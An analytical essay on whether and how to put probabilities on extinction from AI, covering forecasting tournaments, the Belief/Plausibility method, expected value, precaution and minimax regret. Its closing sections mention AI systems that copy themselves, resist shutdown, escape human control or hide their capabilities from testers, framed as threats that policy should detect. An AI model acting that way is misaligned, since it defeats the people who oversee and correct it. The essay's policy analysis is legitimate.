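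Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough to estimate the probability of extinction reliably. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction within 50 years. But the largest recorded attacks killed thousands of people, not billions, and if the line fitted to the data curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower.

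A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate how often one should happen from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how progress in AI leads to a loss of control.

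We might trust a forecaster's own judgement if it had proved good on similar questions. But an excellent record on elections wouldn't make us believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, because the two questions are too different. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, rather than quantitative models.

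Some people answer that a credence is only a degree of belief and needs no past cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's reply that these people must choose a reference class, just as people who count cases do. Before putting a number on something that happens only once, they have to decide how to classify it, though they may not notice that they are doing so.

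Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using extinction forecasts in public policy. They don't mind such forecasts as academic work, and they welcome forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. If it banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, people who use them would lose something valuable because of a probability that nobody could explain to them.

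### Hidden estimates

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that people who refuse to give a number still have an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". The employee asked how large the increase would be and what the range is.

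The employee also gives an invented example of how stating probabilities can reveal a disagreement. One person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if a cyberattack using AI shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%. Their numbers show that they also disagree about what will happen well before any catastrophe.

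The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would make the risk one in a thousand already accounts for

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the risk they started with. This mistake supports the employee's argument. If the first person had called the attack "unlikely" and the catastrophe "very unlikely", nobody could have noticed it.

Stating a probability also makes people accountable. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators published confident headlines on both sides, while the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before the invasion. The forecast was good, but everyone could check it within weeks. The employee also suggests tracking who is repeatedly surprised by AI, but the 2022 tournament showed that good short-term forecasters don't agree about extinction.

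Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* also defends probabilities for one-off events. Alexander argues that forbidding experts to use percentages would make their opinions harder to understand without making them better founded.

### What the two sides disagree about

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. The Metaculus employee says the exact spread of estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying what would happen before a catastrophe. So both sides accept that people can have credences about extinction, but see more practical value in forecasts of nearer events.

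They disagree mainly about what a government may do with an estimate it can't justify. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk and deliberately leave out why forecasters might underestimate it. That burden of proof is a reasonable political principle, since governments shouldn't take away freedoms on a hunch. But it isn't neutral about the danger, because a government that lets companies carry on is also relying on a judgement that doing so is safe enough.

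A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty about the risk also counts against their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high. They don't answer this in the essay, and their rule would be fairer with both requirements.

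Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect a different future from many of the people they criticise. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends making society more resilient and argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the biggest disagreement is over whether AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become vastly more capable. People who disagree about that will disagree about policy whether or not they use percentages.

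### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a compromise in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). Experts would still give probabilities, but would separately report how strong the evidence is on each side.

He explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. Before you roll it, someone asks about your chance of getting a star. There are three reasonable answers:

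- You know of one star among six faces, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Only two faces are definitely not stars, so the evidence leaves a star possible to a degree of 4/6. He calls this Plausibility.
- One of the three faces you have seen is a star, so you might estimate the probability at 1/3.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from ignorance. If you turned the die over and found one more star, Belief, Plausibility and the probability would all be 2/6, and the only uncertainty left would be the randomness of the roll. Lohn thinks that uncertainty about extinction from AI is mostly ignorance, like not knowing what is on the hidden faces.

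An expert's view then has three parts that add up to 100%: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and what is unknown. Belief is the first part, and Plausibility is everything except the second. Lohn converts them into a probability with

probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against).

The table applies this to the die and to some of his examples.

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Unknown | Plausibility | Probability |
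|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| An expert with no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert with almost no evidence | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Sceptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

Both experts say 25%, but one has strong reasons to think a catastrophe won't happen and the other has hardly any reasons either way. A government would probably want to know which of them it was listening to.

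The last two rows use the starting estimates from the adversarial collaboration. The two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, yet both groups could have the same Belief. They would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility. He thinks the groups' Beliefs probably did differ, because the concerned participants were impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones.

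The result also depends on his formula, which leaves out the unknown part. Someone could just as well divide it equally between the two outcomes. The same two rows would then give probabilities of about 25% and 50%, which differ only by a factor of two. Nobody asked the participants how they had accounted for their ignorance when choosing a number.

Alexander takes the opposite view, that a probability doesn't have to show how much evidence is behind it. He would give heads a 50% chance if he knew a coin was fair, and also if he suspected it was biased but didn't know which way. Anyone who wanted to know how much he knew could ask him. That works in a conversation, but people who read "10%" in a headline can't ask, and many of them assume that an expert calculated it. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask every expert who gives them a probability how strong the evidence is that the event will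 happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Combining two experts

The method is harder to apply when experts disagree. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% confident that a catastrophe will happen and another who is 20% confident. Before combining their estimates, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

They might mean "I don't know". Then neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined Belief is

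1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32.

This is higher than either expert's figure because each expert gives a separate reason for concern and neither gives a reason for reassurance. The Plausibility is 1.

The remainders might instead be evidence that no catastrophe will happen. The experts then agree on a catastrophe to a degree of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe to a degree of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Under Yager's rule, the analyst treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03.

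| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two experts can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Ordinary probability theory also combines 15% and 20% into 4.2% if both experts started at 50%, because each then has evidence that lowers the risk. If they had both started at 1% and each had found separate evidence that raised it, the combined probability would be about 81%. An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started can't tell whether their figures are reassuring or alarming.

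Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. If the experts have read the same articles, which is likely in a field as small as AI safety, the analyst counts the same evidence twice. In that case, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging. For the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives a Belief of 0.052, between their individual figures of 0.045 and 0.06.

Lohn acknowledges that different rules give different and sometimes paradoxical results, which he calls an important shortcoming, and that no rule is always best. Asking for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable", and experts may be worse at it than at estimating probabilities, which they have practised more. He also expects that admitting so much ignorance could produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures and lead to more aggressive policies. A headline reporting a "99.7% plausible"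 extinction would mislead readers more than one reporting a 25% chance. Lohn's two questions are more useful than his arithmetic because experts can answer them in words.

### Ranges and scenarios

A simpler way to admit ignorance is to give a range, such as 0.4% to 10%. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence, meaning that the person's evidence doesn't favour any number in the range over the others. This differs from a probability distribution, in which some numbers are more likely than others. Lohn objects that analysts who use distributions have to choose a shape for them and can rarely justify the choice.

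A range is more honest than "10%" for someone who can't choose a single number, but its two ends are as hard to justify as a single number would be. New evidence can also make the range wider. Suppose someone whose range is 0.4% to 10% observes something that is three times as probable if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Their range becomes 1.2% to 25%, which is less precise even though they have learned something. If someone starts with a range from 0% to 100%, no evidence can move either end, so they can never learn anything about the risk.

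Planners can also describe several different futures without assigning probabilities to them, then check how a plan would work in each. Harford gives an example from the strategist Kees van der Heijden, who met planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but had hardly considered what kind of machines would supply it. Harford thinks they should have hired a science-fiction writer, since their forecast could have been perfectly accurate without warning them about laptops and games consoles.

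Exchanging p(doom) figures is often not a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. Two people who say "10%" and "0.4%" may argue about the numbers instead of discussing whether the danger is an AI that escapes human control or a terrorist who uses an AI that follows instructions. Those dangers need different defences. But the figures can start a good conversation if each person then asks what the other's figure is based on.

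Scenarios don't remove the need for estimates, however. A government can't prepare equally for every imaginable future. When it decides which scenarios deserve money, it is estimating their likelihood, even if nobody writes the estimates down.

### When the number matters

The usual way to use a probability in a decision is to calculate expected value. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. This shows when people need to agree on the probability.

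Take two governments, one that puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% and one that puts it at 10%. Each counts only the eight billion people now alive. (The policies and their effects here are invented.)

Each government first considers spending $10 billion on independent testing and emergency plans, which would cut the risk by a tenth. At a risk of 0.4%, this would save 3.2 million lives on average, at about $3,100 each. At 10%, it would save 80 million, at $125 each. Rich countries often spend far more than this to prevent a death, so both governments should approve the plan. A government willing to spend up to $1 million per life would approve it at any risk above about one in 80,000.

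The second proposal is a worldwide ten-year halt to developing more powerful AI. It would halve the risk of extinction but delay medical advances that would have saved 100 million lives.

| | Risk of 0.4% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by the halt, on average | 16 million | 400 million |
| Lives lost through delay | 100 million | 100 million |
| Better choice | no halt | halt |

Here the governments should choose differently, and the right choice changes at a risk of 2.5%. They only have to agree on whether the risk is above or below that level, not on an exact figure. Unfortunately, 2.5% lies between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' medians in the 2022 tournament.

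A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* argues that if a law would halve the risk, a politician can support it without knowing how large the risk is. This is true when the law's drawbacks are small. The halt in this example also halves the risk, but its drawbacks are so large that the politician needs to know how large the risk is before deciding whether to support it.

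The example makes the calculation look more certain than it would be. Nobody knows whether testing would cut the risk by a tenth, and an error there matters as much as an error in the probability. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it isn't clear what the risk would be without safety measures, because companies make AI controllable partly to sell it. The answer also depends on values. If a government thought that extinction was seven times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all future generations, it should choose the halt even at 0.4%.

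### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The main objection to expected value also comes from that last step. Someone who cares about future generations might count ten quadrillion possible lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth 10,000 lives, so almost any policy with even a slight chance of helping would be worth more than ordinary health care. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs everything else. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

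Such reasoning can justify opposite extreme policies. A halt to AI development might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction by AI, while faster progress might have the same chance of preventing extinction by an asteroid. Once the stakes are large enough, the decision depends on differences between probabilities that nobody can estimate.

Probabilities of 0.4% and 10% are too large for the Pascal's wager objection to apply. People reasonably insure their homes against fires that are less likely than either in any given year. The better objection to using these figures is that they are poorly supported. Narayanan and Kapoor make that objection too, and it would apply equally to a poorly supported 50%.

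### Precaution

The precautionary principle can be applied without calculating a probability. Its mild form holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious or irreversible harm. Its strong form requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it. This reverses the burden of proof in Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, under which those who want restrictions must prove that the restrictions are needed.

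The post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* distinguishes caution about what you believe from caution about what you do. Early in the COVID pandemic, many experts said there wasn't enough evidence that masks worked, and didn't suggest wearing them anyway. They were cautious about making claims but not about the disease. Scientists can refuse to predict extinction from AI and still support safeguards against it.

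The principle needs some threshold, or people would have to guard against every disaster they can imagine. Chappell sets it at a 1% chance of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving. One commenter thinks the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade is far below 1% unless there is evidence to the contrary, and sees little such evidence. That position is hard to defend after the past two years of AI progress, but the general worry about thresholds is fair. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years a 5% chance, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high. People who say that the risk from AI must be at least 1% may be making the same mistake.

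The main objection to precaution is that the cautious option can be dangerous too. The forum user wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The user predicts that investors would lose confidence during a pause and that progress would be very hard to restart. If so, a temporary halt could become a very long one, and many people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Someone who applies the strong form of the precautionary principle to AI should therefore also apply it to the halt, and it may forbid both.

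### Policies that work for many estimates

Decision theorists call a situation deeply uncertain when people can't agree on the probabilities or on how the system works. One response is to look for policies that do reasonably well whichever estimate is right. Testing and emergency plans easily qualify in the example above, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to favour such policies.

For harder choices, planners often compare regrets, meaning how much worse each option would turn out than the best one available. They choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table shows the regrets for the ten-year halt, in expected lives.

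| If the right estimate is | Regret from halting | Regret from not halting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 84 million | 0 |
| 4% | 0 | 60 million |
| 10% | 0 | 300 million |
| 50% | 0 | 1.9 billion |

If the planner considers estimates from 0.4% to 4%, the largest regret from halting is 84 million and the largest from not halting is 60 million, so the planner should not halt. If the range goes up to 10%, the planner should halt. The last row is plausible, since the AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all. The method therefore moves the dispute about numbers to which estimates are reasonable enough to include, and gives a lot of influence to whoever has the highest one. This is why the Metaculus employee was right to ask Narayanan and Kapoor for their range.

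Institutions can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding in stages. The Cosmos Institute lists what they already do without a reliable figure, such as funding several approaches, starting with cheap, reversible measures, and setting thresholds for observable harms. For example, governments could agree now to halt development if independent testers find that an AI can copy itself and resist being shut down. This rule could be acceptable to worried people who expect such a finding, and also to sceptics, who would expect the rule never to take effect.

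Such an agreement works only if the warning comes while there is still time to prevent the harm. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly, or to hide what it can do, may think the testers will find out too late. They will want to halt development now, which would be extremely expensive if they are wrong. To persuade anyone else, they have to argue that the risk is high enough to justify the expense.
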